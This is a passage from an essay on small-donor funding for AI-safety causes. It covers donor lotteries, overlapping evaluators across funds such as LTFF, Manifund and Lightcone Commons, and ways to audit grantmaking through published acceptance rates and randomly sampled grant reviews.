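A donor lottery pools small gifts without donors having to choose an expert in advance. Suppose 100 people put in $1,000 each, and one of them, picked at random, decides where all $100,000 goes. Each has a 1 per cent chance of directing the whole pool, so on average each still directs $1,000.

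The lottery makes research more worthwhile. Suppose 40 hours of research would allow a donor to do 20 per cent more good. For someone giving $1,000, that is like giving another $200, or $5 for each hour. For the lottery winner, who directs $100,000, it is like giving another $20,000, or $500 an hour. Only the winner has to do the research, so the group spends 40 hours on it instead of 4,000.

Entrants don't need to worry much about the judgement of the other 99, because a careless donor directs $1,000 on average with or without the lottery. But the lottery makes the worst mistakes bigger. Someone who would have given $1,000 to a harmful project might now give it $100,000, which could be enough to get it started.

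The winner may also be a beginner with no contacts in the field. If people find out who won, grifters will know whom to target. The organiser needs to hold the money safely and run a draw that everyone can check, perhaps using a public random number generated after entries close. A lottery is a poor way to build committed support, because 99 of the 100 entrants never choose where the money goes.

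A winner who feels unqualified to allocate the money can still give it to a fund. They could also join Lightcone Commons, since $100,000 is exactly the contribution required of a funder. Spending ten hours choosing an evaluator would be sensible, although the platform's fees would come to $5,000.

### Who judges the judges?

Many of these arrangements rely on the same people, so a donor who splits $300 between three of them may still be relying on the same few judges. Habryka helped to manage the LTFF, was an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, and now runs Lightcone Commons. His nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, was due to receive $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, partly as matching funds. Zvi evaluates projects for both that fund and Lightcone Commons. *Find funding fast* reports that a new small-grants programme chose three Manifund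 regrantors as its first reviewers.

This would be hard to avoid completely, because people who know enough to judge the work usually know the people doing it. The March of Dimes also relied on scientists it funded, but its donors could eventually see whether the vaccine worked.

| Arrangement | Takes small gifts? | Who chooses the grants | What outsiders can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
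| Long-Term Future Fund | Not any more | Part-time managers | Grants database; reports and acceptance rates up to March 2024 | Depended on a few people, who left |
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes | Small full-time team | Grants database; quarterly reports promised | No track record yet |
| Manifund regranting | Yes | Individual experts | Each grant, with reasons | One person can fund a friend |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No | Evaluators, weighted by Tallinn | Amount each panel recommended; list of what more money would fund | Too little time per application |
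| Lightcone Commons | No | Funders and the evaluators they follow | Evaluations stay on the platform | Outsiders can't check the reasoning |
| Donor lottery | Yes | The winner | Whatever the winner publishes | The winner may know very little |

A fund can easily write a rule against managers funding their own employers, but friendships are harder to deal with. In a small field, banning grants to friends would exclude many of the best applicants. The fund could instead publish the connection beside the grant, for example that a manager and a grantee used to work together, and let donors decide whether it bothers them.

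Donors could also learn a lot from a fund's refusals. Naming rejected applicants would embarrass them and might put others off applying, but a fund could publish separate acceptance rates for applicants its managers already knew and for strangers. A gap wouldn't prove favouritism, since the managers may know good people, but a very large one should worry donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of what more money would fund is a gentler way to publish near misses. It includes groups that are not on the list of 2025 grants, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, and presents them as good places to give.

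Reviews of old grants would be more useful if somebody other than the fund chose which ones to review. For example, an outsider could pick 30 of Manifund's 331 grants at random and report on all of them. If a tenth of the 331 had gone to people who did no useful work, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those grants. At $1,000 per review, this would cost $30,000, or 0.6 per cent of the money Manifund's regrantors have given out. The reviewer could find out whether the grantees did what they had promised and whether independent specialists thought the work was competent, but couldn't measure how much safer the grants had made the world.

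A financial audit is easier to arrange than a review of the research, but while it can catch theft, it can't identify worthless research. For that, donors need a reviewer who understands the subject and doesn't depend on the fund for work. Giving What We Can already evaluates some funds for donors, so it could commission such reviews. However, it belongs to the same movement as several of these funds, and sceptical donors might prefer a university researcher who has never applied to the funds for money.
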